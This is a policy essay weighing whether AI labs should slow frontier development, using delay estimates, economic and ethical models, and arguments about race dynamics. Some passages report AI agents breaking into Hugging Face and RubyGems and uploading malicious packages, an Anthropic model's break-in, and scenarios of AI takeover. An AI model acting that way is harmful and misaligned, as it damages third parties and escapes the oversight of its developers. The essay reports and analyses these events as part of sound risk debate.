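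An evaluator can't measure a faster trend until a new model's test scores are available, and by then the lab has already done the research that produced the model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking it had not. If experts with access to the data can't agree in November about what happened in July, a lab probably can't rely on a plan to move fast and then slow down at the right moment.

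This doesn't mean the models are already out of control. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low. Mowshowitz, one of the most worried commentators, accepts that in practice safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems.

### Failures that nobody could undo

If people could repair every failure, AI companies would have a good case for pressing on and learning from accidents. The attack on Hugging Face fits that approach fairly well, since it did little damage and the labs learned a lot from it. But nobody can recall a dangerous model once criminals have copies of its weights. Amodei's imagined botnet would fall in between, because people could presumably clean up the internet eventually, at enormous cost.

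The most extreme possibility is that AI systems take control from humans and keep it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks this could happen within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and considers it realistic but unlikely that humanity will lose control of its future that year.

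These are judgments by well-informed people, and they could easily be wrong, since there is no record of past AI takeovers from which to estimate the odds. The lack of a record isn't very reassuring, though, because after a takeover people would no longer be in charge to keep one.

Even a fairly small chance of permanent disaster can justify a delay that would be excessive for an ordinary risk, provided that the delay makes the disaster less likely. This is because a lab that waits can usually go ahead later, but it can't undo a permanent disaster.

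### Turning time into safety

The most direct evidence that a delay can be useful comes from Anthropic. Amodei said that delaying its next pretraining run allowed the company to move people to security and monitoring, and to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. This figure is the company's own, and it doesn't show how serious the issues were or how many the company would have fixed without the delay.

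These were also security problems, where it is easier to turn time into progress than in alignment, because engineers can test whether they have closed a hole. A researcher who has spent six weeks trying to make a model more honest may have only made it better at appearing honest.

Amodei is optimistic about alignment because he thinks that the risk depends on how people build AI and that the right choices can make the risk "very small". He also expects well-built AI models to be among the best tools for defending against badly built ones.

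Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the course of AI, disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align a superintelligence with high confidence, even if AI helps with the research, and he calls the companies' plans for such help "nebulous". Mowshowitz similarly doubts that running a lab well with moderate caution would be enough.

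The disagreement changes how much one extra year would help. If dangerous models will otherwise arrive soon, and you think the remaining work on alignment is equally likely to take any length of time up to three years, an extra year raises the chance of finishing in time by about 33 percentage points. If you think the work could take up to twenty years, the same year adds only 5 points. Reducing the chance of a permanent disaster by 5 points is still worth a great deal, but someone who expects the work to take that long will want a much longer slowdown. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international deal. His group's main proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would pause frontier development for a couple of years to build what Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* calls "scaffolding" for safe development.

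If AI models can do much of the alignment research themselves, the timing of a slowdown matters as well as its length. Researchers might achieve more in a month with a strong model than in a year with a weak one, so it would make sense to save the slowdown until models are stronger. But people would still have to check the work, and a badly aligned model might be a poor assistant for alignment research.

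A lab would also gain much less from slowing its training if it didn't move anybody to safety work. Fist and colleagues aren't sure that pacing is worth its downsides, but if it becomes necessary, they want companies to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

The company must also be willing to act on what it learns. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in the summer of 2026, partly to run more safety tests on Astra. By Rodriguez's account, the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

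### How much time would the proposed limits buy?

The AI Futures Project has estimated this with a computer model of AI progress. Lifland reports results for three measures. Amodei recommends that all frontier labs wait 60 to 90 days before letting a new AI model help improve its successors. The other two are Anthropic's 14-day version of this wait, which it is trying out, and its six-week pretraining delay.

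| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days* | 2 to 3 days* |

*Lifland gives one figure here, for the arrival of dangerous capabilities in general.

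Delaying a training run by six weeks gains only two or three days because Anthropic's other research continues while the run waits. The run starts late but benefits from six more weeks of ideas. The company's existing models also keep helping with the research.

A waiting period slows the loop itself, because each new model starts helping with research two weeks late. It therefore contributes less to the next model, which also has to wait. These delays add up over several generations, which is probably why the effect is about twice as large for the later milestone, white-collar work. A waiting period also gives testers some time with each model before it influences its successors, a benefit that doesn't appear in the table.

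These figures are very uncertain. They are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes, and Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. The estimate for the longest waiting period generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The estimate for 14 days assumes that the wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid automation, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. The results also depend on how much AI contributes to research, since waiting to use new models would hardly slow a lab down if those models hardly helped.

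Lifland's group favours much stronger measures, so it has some interest in finding that mild ones do little. But even if its estimates are quite far off, the waiting period Amodei recommends would gain less than the year or two he hopes for. The group estimates that it would delay fully automated research by about two months, and that the steps his own company has taken would delay it by a few weeks at most. The agency he wants to put in charge could lengthen the waiting period substantially, and would probably have to do so to achieve the delay he wants.

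### What if computing power piles up?

A common objection to pausing is that companies would keep buying chips during the pause and use them all when it ended. Suppose a lab trains a new model every year, each with twice as much computing power as the last. If it skips a year but keeps buying chips, its next model will use four times as much as the last one. The lab is then back on its old schedule, so safety researchers have gained no extra time before the more dangerous model arrives, and they have lost the chance to study the model the lab skipped.

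This can happen, but the example makes catching up look too easy. A lab can accumulate chips during a pause, but it can't recover the hours they sit idle. It also learns how to train a large model partly by training slightly smaller ones, and it can't buy that experience afterwards. The objection is therefore much stronger if a lab stops only its large training runs than if it also stops research, because continued research lets ideas accumulate along with the chips.

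Extra chips also buy less capability than one might expect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability requires multiplying the computing power, rather than adding a fixed amount. If a step took ten times as much, a lab that tripled its supply during a pause would gain only about half a step. (By the same reasoning, taking chips away from a lab slows it down less than one might hope.)

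The remedy is to end a pause gradually. A rule could limit how much more computing power each training run may use than the last, and require a period of testing between runs. In the example, the lab would have to train and study the doubled model before attempting the quadrupled one, so it couldn't make up the lost year while the rule held. It would also have to explain to its shareholders why it owned a lot of expensive chips that it couldn't use for its biggest runs.

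## What would a slowdown cost?

A slowdown could hurt many people besides shareholders left with idle chips. Someone who is ill today might die a few months before a cure arrives, when faster AI progress would have delivered it in time. People who build data centres could lose their jobs, and savers could lose part of their pensions. Estimates of these losses depend a good deal on whether you count what AI has already done or what people expect it to do.

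### Cures that arrive later

In the same essay where he asks for a slowdown, Amodei says he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. He mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about AI, even a short delay could mean that a great many people die of diseases that would otherwise have been cured in time.

AI's existing contributions to medicine are more modest. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones mentions protein folding, drug discovery and the reading of images. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But to turn knowledge of a protein's shape into a cure, researchers still have to design a drug and test it on patients.

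The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, thinks a superintelligence could find cures for all diseases. But he doubts that models just short of that level would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then take time to reach patients around the world. Even so, if a discovery comes a year late and the trials take as long as ever, patients get the treatment a year late too. The delay would do less harm only if promising drugs were already queuing for trials, because a new drug would then have had to wait anyway.

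AlphaFold is also a specialised program, and a limit on training the most capable general models wouldn't stop anyone from using it or building others like it. But the forecasts of curing most diseases rely on general models much more capable than today's, which a slowdown would delay. So the medical benefits most at risk are mainly ones nobody has seen yet. They may still be real, but their size is very hard to estimate for that reason.

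Computer security is a partial exception. Mozilla's 271 fixes to Firefox are a documented benefit of an Anthropic frontier model, and they would have come later if Anthropic had trained the model later. Bostrom points out that a pause could also leave people exposed for longer to the dangers of existing AI, without better AI to help them.

### Jobs, savings and the AI boom

AI supports the American economy partly through the stock market. The billions of dollars that companies have invested in AI were critical to the market's strong gains of the past few years, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026). People tend to spend more when their savings grow. AI spending also pays for chips and data centres, which count as investment in the national accounts.

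Estimates of how much this investment adds to growth will be much too high if they don't subtract imports. Suppose a company spends $100 million on an American data centre, including $60 million on imported chips. The spending adds only $40 million to American output, because the chips count as another country's output.

Economic growth that depends on AI can be more fragile than it looks, because it depends on the change in spending from year to year. If a company builds a data centre one year and an identical one the next, its builders keep their jobs, but the second data centre adds nothing to that year's growth. Growth could therefore fall noticeably if AI companies merely stopped increasing their spending.

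Investors had their first chance to react to Amodei's September essay on Monday the 14th. The S&P 500 fell by 0.48% that day and its technology sector by 1.67%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Two funds that hold chipmakers' shares lost 4.4% and 5.3%, according to Asianet Newsable's *S&P 500, Nasdaq, Dow Drop On Chipmaker Weakness, Treasury Yield Pressure*.

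Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, fell by more than 3%, while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, explains that investors were separating the companies that need endless spending on AI from those that could profit by cutting it. Software makers such as Adobe and Workday also rallied, after falling in earlier sessions on fears of competition from AI companies. Part of Nvidia's loss was therefore a gain for shareholders in companies such as Meta, which keep the money they don't spend on chips. Max Kettner of HSBC called the fears of a slowdown "overblown" and thought a slower build-up might eventually make AI companies more profitable, according to Bloomberg's *Global markets fall sharply as AI slowdown worries hit chipmakers* (2026).

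The essay probably didn't cause the whole fall in the index. Oil prices rose that day, traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, and the yield on ten-year government bonds briefly passed 5% for the first time since 2023, according to The Business Times' *US stocks*. The small fall is also a poor estimate of what a real slowdown would cost, because many investors didn't believe there would be one. Asianet Newsable quotes Giuseppe Sette of the research firm Reflexivity as saying that with China in the race, "we don't expect any major slowdown".

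The reaction to the November essay is even harder to interpret. Anthropic had told investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Yet its shares rose about 7% on the morning its six-week delay made the news. Tech Trenches takes this as a sign that investors didn't see the delay as a cost, but also notes that many index funds had to buy the shares that day regardless. Adobe and Workday shares, which had risen in September, fell. Mynavi News links this to Amodei's remark that Anthropic was replacing outside software with programs it built itself, a remark unrelated to slowing down.

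If a real slowdown caused a long fall in share prices, investors in chipmakers would suffer first. Ordinary savers would lose money too, because pension funds often hold shares in all the big companies. Lenders could lose money on data centres that earned less than their owners had expected. In a recession, some people who had never owned shares and had gained very little from the boom would also lose their jobs. Some of this might happen anyway if companies have been spending more on AI than it can earn. In that case, the slowdown would only bring those losses forward.

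### Would people stop using AI?

Much of the economic gain from AI comes from businesses using it, and they don't need a new frontier model to do that. An insurance company that has just begun to process claims with an existing model can continue while Anthropic waits to train the next one. Companies also take a long time to reorganise work around a new technology, and Jones cites research suggesting that growth might even slow at first while they do, as happened with electricity. A six-week delay at the frontier would make no noticeable difference to a company that is three years behind in using AI.

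A long slowdown would eventually matter to customers, since some jobs are too difficult for today's models and new models often do old jobs more cheaply. Investors also fund data centres partly because they expect better models to create enough demand to fill them. If those expectations fell, there might be fewer computers to run the existing models. But a lab that trained less could use some of the freed chips to serve customers, which would make the existing models cheaper or faster.

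The effect depends on which activity slows. Holding back a finished model immediately hurts the customers who would have used it, as it did businesses that wanted Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's 14-day rule, by contrast, doesn't stop the company from selling the new model in the meantime. Poorly written rules could do more harm than either. Bostrom warns that regulation might slow useful applications without reducing the real danger.

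### How much risk is growth worth?

A slowdown might be worth it to avoid a catastrophe, even if it would be expensive. Jones built a simple mathematical model of this trade-off. He supposes that advanced AI makes people's consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He writes that these numbers are "completely made up" and uses them to find out which assumptions matter.

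Economists estimate what a year of life is worth from the amounts people pay to avoid small risks of death. For an American, Jones puts it at about $250,000, or six times the $40,000 that an average person consumes in a year. If *v* is this ratio, *g* is the growth rate and *δ* (delta) is the annual risk, then running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

*δ* × *v* < *g*.

At the start, the left side is 1% × 6, or 6%, which is less than the 10% gain. But *v* rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and need money less. They should stop when *v* reaches 10.

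How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. One common assumption, logarithmic utility, is that each doubling of a person's income adds the same amount of wellbeing. Then *v* rises so slowly that the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years. People end up 55 times as rich if they survive, but they have a one in three chance of dying. Another common assumption is that each doubling closes only half the remaining distance to a maximum level of wellbeing. The best choice is then to stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of dying.

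The second assumption is more cautious because it implies that the average American already has six-sevenths of the greatest possible wellbeing, so even unlimited wealth would add only a sixth to it. Under the logarithmic assumption, wellbeing has no maximum, and Jones finds this unappealing because it would justify almost any gamble for infinite wealth. The size of the risk also matters a lot. If it is 2% a year instead of 1%, the left side starts at 12%, and people shouldn't run the AI at all under either assumption.

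Jones's second model replaces the annual risk with a single risk taken at the start. It also considers AI that halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth taking.

| How quickly extra money loses value | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (close to logarithmic) | 35% | 57% |
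| Quickly (the second assumption above) | 4.9% | 29% |
| Very quickly | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer life makes such a difference because additional years don't lose value the way additional money does. People who would take only a small risk to become richer might take a large one to avoid dying of cancer. So the argument for accepting a large risk depends mainly on medical forecasts, which are less certain than the economic benefits of models already in use.

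However, the model compares using AI with never using it, while a lab that slows down can usually go ahead later. A 4% risk might be worth taking if the only alternative were to give up AI forever, but still be foolish if a year's work could reduce it to 2%. Jones accepts that waiting may be best while the risk can still be lowered. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added pauses to the model, and in corrected calculations posted in August 2025, a pause is the best choice in some cases.

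### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom has considered the timing directly, and only from the point of view of people who are already alive. He says that developing superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day. Living people have about 40 years left on average, and he estimates that they would have 1,400 if medicine could keep their risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it increases the average time they have left when

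(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

That figure depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the same calculation would put the limit at 33%. The calculation again compares only building superintelligence now with never building it. When Bostrom allows for waiting, the best delay depends on the starting risk and how quickly safety work reduces it. If safety work halves the risk every year, then by his formula the best delay is about two and a half years for a starting risk of 20%, and zero for a starting risk of 1%.

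This simple version makes waiting look worse than it is. It spreads deaths evenly over time, so one person in 40 dies each year, but the actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day is only about one person in 130 a year. It therefore overestimates deaths during a short delay by a factor of about three.

In more elaborate versions, the best plan is often to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full use. Like Amodei, Bostrom thinks safety researchers learn more from capable models, and he expects them to learn fastest once they can study the actual system.

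People also differ in what they stand to gain. An 85-year-old with heart disease may not live through a five-year delay, while a healthy student almost certainly will. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer AI to arrive sooner. Jones's model similarly implies that poor people would take bigger risks, because extra money is worth more to them. Both conclusions assume that the benefits would reach these people, but poor countries often wait years for medicines that rich ones already have.

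The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's position abhorrent. Häggström is 58 and thinks AI might kill him before he is 65. But Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and in a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that it leaves out other important factors.

### An illustration with 60 million deaths

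A much simpler calculation shows what each side has to believe. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths. A year's delay would then result in 6 million deaths that AI would have prevented. There are about 8 billion people, so reducing the risk of killing everyone by 0.075 percentage points would save 6 million lives on average (0.00075 × 8 billion). If the delay reduces the risk by more than that, it saves lives overall.

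Changing either number can reverse the verdict:

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost in a year's delay | Delay cuts the risk by 0.01 points (saves 800,000) | By 0.1 points (saves 8 million) | By 1 point (saves 80 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600,000 | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| 10% | 6 million | Go ahead | Wait | Wait |
| 50% | 30 million | Go ahead | Go ahead | Wait |
| 100% | 60 million | Go ahead | Go ahead | Wait |

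The last column is always "wait" because only about 0.75% of people die in a year. Anyone who thinks a year's delay would reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point should favour it, even if AI would prevent every death. Someone who thinks the total risk is one in 10,000 should want to go ahead unless AI would save very few lives. Arguments about slowing down often seem to be about ethics but are really about how much a delay would reduce the risk and how many lives AI would save.

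The sum treats all deaths alike, but many of the people who die each year are old. If AI would give them only a few more years, counting years of life instead of lives would strengthen the case for waiting. It also assumes that slowing the labs for a year delays the medical benefits by a year, which would be too pessimistic if trials were the bottleneck. And a delay could increase the risk if it let a more reckless developer take the lead. (Donald Trump fears losing the lead to China, and answered the calls for a slowdown with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as quoted in Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026).)

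Small delays also need to reduce the risk by much less to be worthwhile. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days. If it delays the benefits equally, and AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, around 40,000 people would die who would otherwise have been saved. To make up for those deaths, the postponement would have to reduce the risk by only 0.0005 percentage points.

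### People who don't exist yet

Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. Suppose that 100 billion more people would otherwise be born, which would take less than 800 years at the current number of births per year. If their lives count as much as those of people alive today, the break-even point in the illustration falls from 0.075 percentage points to less than 0.006.

Bostrom (2003) argues in *Astronomical Waste* that if the aim is to have as many good lives as possible, reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than avoiding delay. He calculates that if people eventually settled other star systems, every second of delay would lose the chance of more than ten trillion human lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a tiny fraction of the time available, while extinction loses all of it. He concludes that reducing the risk of extinction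 by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

This argument has little force for the many people who don't think we have a duty to bring extra people into existence. His 2026 paper leaves it out and argues for much less delay, so how long a slowdown is justified depends heavily on whether we have that duty.

Jones finds that caring more about the future can raise the acceptable risk from AI instead of lowering it. If AI would halve the death rate, later generations would live longer too, and the acceptable risk rises to over 90%. But that figure comes from comparing using AI with never using it. If people can get the same benefits a year later and more safely, later generations lose almost nothing from the delay.

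### Who agreed to the risk?

In Bostrom's surgery comparison, a few companies would be operating on 8 billion people, and they have asked hardly any of them. Someone could accept all his figures and still think this was wrong, just as a surgeon may not operate without the patient's consent merely because the operation would probably help.

People who want to go faster can reply that a delay lacks consent too. A woman with a year to live might take the gamble, and nobody has asked her whether she is willing to wait. This is a serious objection, but the cases differ somewhat. If she dies during a delay, her disease kills her, whereas a company's actions would kill the victims of an AI catastrophe. Most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them. If a death a company causes counts as ten times as bad as one it fails to prevent, the break-even point falls from 0.075 percentage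 points to 0.0075.

Nobody can get all 8 billion people to agree, and if everyone had a veto, no country could build an airport. For smaller risks, public authorities usually decide how much danger a business may impose on its neighbours. Amodei says that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would leave more time for public debate. His proposed legislation would at least put the question to elected representatives, but only in the United States, and most of the people at risk live in other countries.

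## Must a company hold back if its rivals will not?

The head of an AI company could accept that the company puts billions of people at risk without asking them, and still think that stopping would not help them. If a careful company stops, the argument goes, a less careful one will build the same thing, perhaps a few months later, and everyone will be in more danger. This is the main defence of taking part in the race, and many people inside the labs sincerely believe it. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that building AI too fast is reckless, but that not building it may leave it to authoritarian governments.

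The argument is much older than the AI industry. Its best-known version is about a chemist.

### George's job offer

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams imagines George, a young chemist who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife has to support the family. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. When George says he opposes such weapons, the older man replies that the research will go on anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would pursue the work with more zeal.

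A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, will tell George to take the job, because his family will be better off and the weapons will arrive later. Williams thought this was the wrong answer, and it also bothered him that consequentialism makes the question so easy. Under consequentialism, George is as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself. Williams thought each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments his life is built on, and if he must drop it whenever somebody else's plans mean that dropping it would have better results, he loses what Williams called his integrity.

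It is doubtful whether a company can have integrity in this sense, but its employees can. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026 after seeing "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Landymore complains in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that Sharma gave almost no specifics and that people who resign from labs are often advertising their own virtue.

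The obvious objection to Williams is that other people may suffer for George's integrity. If the zealous chemist finishes a weapon that George would have delayed, George's refusal will be little comfort to its victims. Jonathan Glover shared this suspicion of keeping one's own hands clean when doing so harms others. But in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), he also argued that people use the excuse in his title too freely.

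Glover imagines a hundred bandits who raid a village where each of a hundred people has a bowl of a hundred beans. In the first raid, each bandit takes a different villager's bowl. The bandits then begin to have moral doubts, so in the next raid each of them takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the difference any one bandit makes, but the villagers end up just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, even when his share is spread across all the villagers.

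The same reasoning applies to a lab that says it speeds up the field only slightly. Suppose, for illustration, that speeding up AI by a year adds one percentage point to the chance that it kills everyone, or 80 million deaths on average. A company that brings dangerous AI forward by a week would then add about 1.5 million deaths on average.

### Acts that do no harm by themselves

The bean example doesn't fully answer the older chemist, though. The villagers would have kept a few more beans if one bandit had stayed at home, whereas somebody else will do George's work if he refuses it.

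Derek Parfit discussed this kind of case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arguing that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. Parfit would say that the two hunters who fatally shoot a man at the same moment killed him together. The people who together do the harm, he says, are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently.

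If five labs can each build a dangerous model, and the danger would go away only if all five stopped, then all five share responsibility for it. None of them can excuse itself by pointing to the other four, especially when their leaders have said publicly that the race is too fast.

This gives the labs a strong reason to stop together if they can, but it is much less clear that it requires one lab to stop alone. The second hunter's bullet does the victim no good, whereas a careful lab claims that its presence makes everyone safer. If that is true, leaving would make things worse, which Parfit's principle doesn't require anyone to do.

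Chiara Lepora, a doctor who has worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin take a position between Williams and the consequentialists. Their book *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) is about people who contribute to other people's wrongs. On their account, a contributor deserves more blame the worse the wrong is, the more she contributes, and the more freely and knowingly she does it. She deserves still more if she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A contribution can count even if it turned out to be unnecessary, as long as it might have been needed.

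But Lepora and Goodin think complicity is sometimes the right choice. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, aid workers fed refugees in camps controlled by killers, who took some of the aid. If the aid workers left, innocent people might starve. Some organisations left and others stayed. On Lepora and Goodin's view, those that stayed may have made the best choice available and still have had something to answer for, which gave them a reason to keep as much food as possible away from the killers.

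A lab builds its own models, so it is more than an accomplice to the dangers they pose. Complicity better describes the lab's contribution to its rivals' racing and the position of the lab's employees. It also suggests that George could take the job but could not then set his objections aside.

### Is the company replaceable?

The older chemist knows exactly what will happen if George refuses, but nobody knows what will happen if an AI company holds back. George's case differs from a lab's in two ways that weaken the lab's defence.

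George would fill a vacancy that somebody else would otherwise fill. But when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start their company in 2021, OpenAI carried on, so the field gained a competitor. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, jokes that people started xAI to stop Anthropic from winning, Anthropic to stop OpenAI, and OpenAI to stop DeepMind. That simplifies the history, but each attempt to keep AI out of the wrong hands did add another company developing it.

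George would also do some good by working slowly, since the older chemist wants him in the laboratory partly because the other candidate is too keen. If a lab justifies its work by pointing to reckless rivals but works as fast as they do, it cannot claim to do good by slowing the work, only to be more careful than they are.

Still, a lab is partly replaceable, because the companies compete for the same researchers and chips. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. If Anthropic closed, its rivals would want much of that computing power. But suppliers might build less with one fewer big customer, so the rivals probably wouldn't get all of it.

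*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) makes one of the most detailed arguments that Anthropic has sped up the race. Its author, Shaya Zarkesh, joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead an internal research infrastructure team, and left about three months before publishing the letter. He says, without giving figures, that Anthropic pushed the frontier forward itself, pressured OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, and sped up Chinese companies through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If he is right about distillation, it is particularly awkward for a company that wants to keep authoritarian states from getting powerful AI first, because improving Claude also helps the companies that train on its outputs.

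Zarkesh also describes how Anthropic's position shifted. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Along the way, it dropped a promise to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. Each step is easy to defend if you think the most careful company should stay in front, but that reasoning has no obvious stopping point.

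He thinks it also distorts how the company sees its competitors. The better Anthropic thinks of OpenAI, the harder it is to justify its speed on safety grounds, so it has an incentive to think badly of OpenAI. He admits that he didn't recognise how biased he was in this way until he had left. This is a good reason to want evidence about a lab's rivals from somebody other than the lab, though it doesn't show that OpenAI is trustworthy.

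Anthropic seems to have been somewhat more careful in 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and outside researchers said in September that OpenAI agents had also attacked the software repository RubyGems in May and uploaded hundreds of malicious packages (Rai, *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, 2026). But by then Anthropic had found a fourth break-in by one of its own models, dating from January. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton writes that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face partly through luck. If so, replacing Anthropic with an average rival would make less difference than its defenders think.

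### The race to the top

Amodei has a more ambitious defence than replaceability, which is that Anthropic makes its rivals safer too, through what he calls a "race to the top". Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and its detailed accounts of risk help the public oversee the whole industry. Responsible practices also attract talented people, so competitors have to match those practices. When candidates join Anthropic because of one, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

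One of the best public examples of a company acting first and a rival following is the use of embedded evaluators, independent assessors with access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to using them in September 2026 without waiting for other companies, and Business Standard reported that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. But the attack on Hugging Face had already given OpenAI a strong reason to accept outside scrutiny, so it might have done something similar anyway.

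Amodei admits a tension in the strategy, since being ahead gives a company more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, though as the company's co-founder he would find it very hard to conclude otherwise.

Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is running two races at once, one to superintelligence and one to better safety practices, and that it draws its rivals into both. This would be worthwhile if the practices were good enough, but he thinks even Anthropic's are "woefully inadequate". He adds that a company can race to the top from second place or a tie for first. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the strategy still works from those positions, just less powerfully. Mowshowitz also worries, to a lesser degree, that the recruiting method could mislead other companies, because candidates who want to seem a good fit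 for Anthropic may praise a practice they don't care about.

Rivals can also start competing to act more responsibly. Zarkesh praises OpenAI for publishing its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, without any assurance that its competitors would publish theirs. He accepts that OpenAI may expect to benefit if the industry adopts this practice to control its pace.

A simple illustration with invented figures shows how the two races combine. Risk here means the chance of a catastrophe, in percentage points.

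| Company's position | Risk removed by its practices | Risk added by its speed | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads the field | 1 point | 2 points | 1 point more risk |
| Leads the field, with the figures reversed | 2 points | 1 point | 1 point less risk |
| Stays close behind the leader | 0.8 points | 0.5 points | 0.3 points less risk |

The company in the first row makes the world more dangerous, even though its safety work is real and valuable. Mowshowitz suggests that it could move to the last row, where it would lose a little influence and cause much less acceleration.

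Replaceability can change both columns. If rivals would have supplied half of the speed anyway, the 2 points in the first row shrink to 1, and the company breaks even. But if rivals would also have developed half of its safety practices without it, the benefit shrinks to half a point, and the company does net harm again. Anyone who says that Anthropic's speed is replaceable but its safety work is not needs evidence that its rivals neglect safety.

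Some of the evidence needed to replace these invented figures should exist inside the labs. Anthropic held back Mythos in the spring of 2026 and has since postponed a pretraining run. If OpenAI and Google relaxed their schedules in response, Anthropic was setting the pace, but if they carried on as before, it probably wasn't. Meeting minutes might show whether managers moved a training run forward because a competitor had released something. To estimate the safety benefits on the other side, one would want to know which safety practices rivals copied, whether they had already planned them, and how many accidents the practices prevented. Embedded evaluators at several companies could find out some of this.

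It would be harder to find out where Anthropic's staff and money would have gone without it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to imagine this before joining the company, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He felt worse about the world without Anthropic, mainly because he thinks it is unusually likely to do good things that only a frontier lab can do, and that these outweigh its contribution to the race. But he was less sure of this than he would have liked. Zarkesh, who had worked there for almost two years, made a similar comparison and leaned towards the opposite conclusion.

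### Should employees leave?

George's problem is closer to an AI researcher's than to a company's, because a lab will fill the vacancy if a researcher turns down the job. But few AI researchers could give poverty as a reason for taking it, as George could.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on 8 September 2026. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought staff at OpenAI had not fully taken in what was at stake. He believed staff at Anthropic had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought nobody else would be as responsible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

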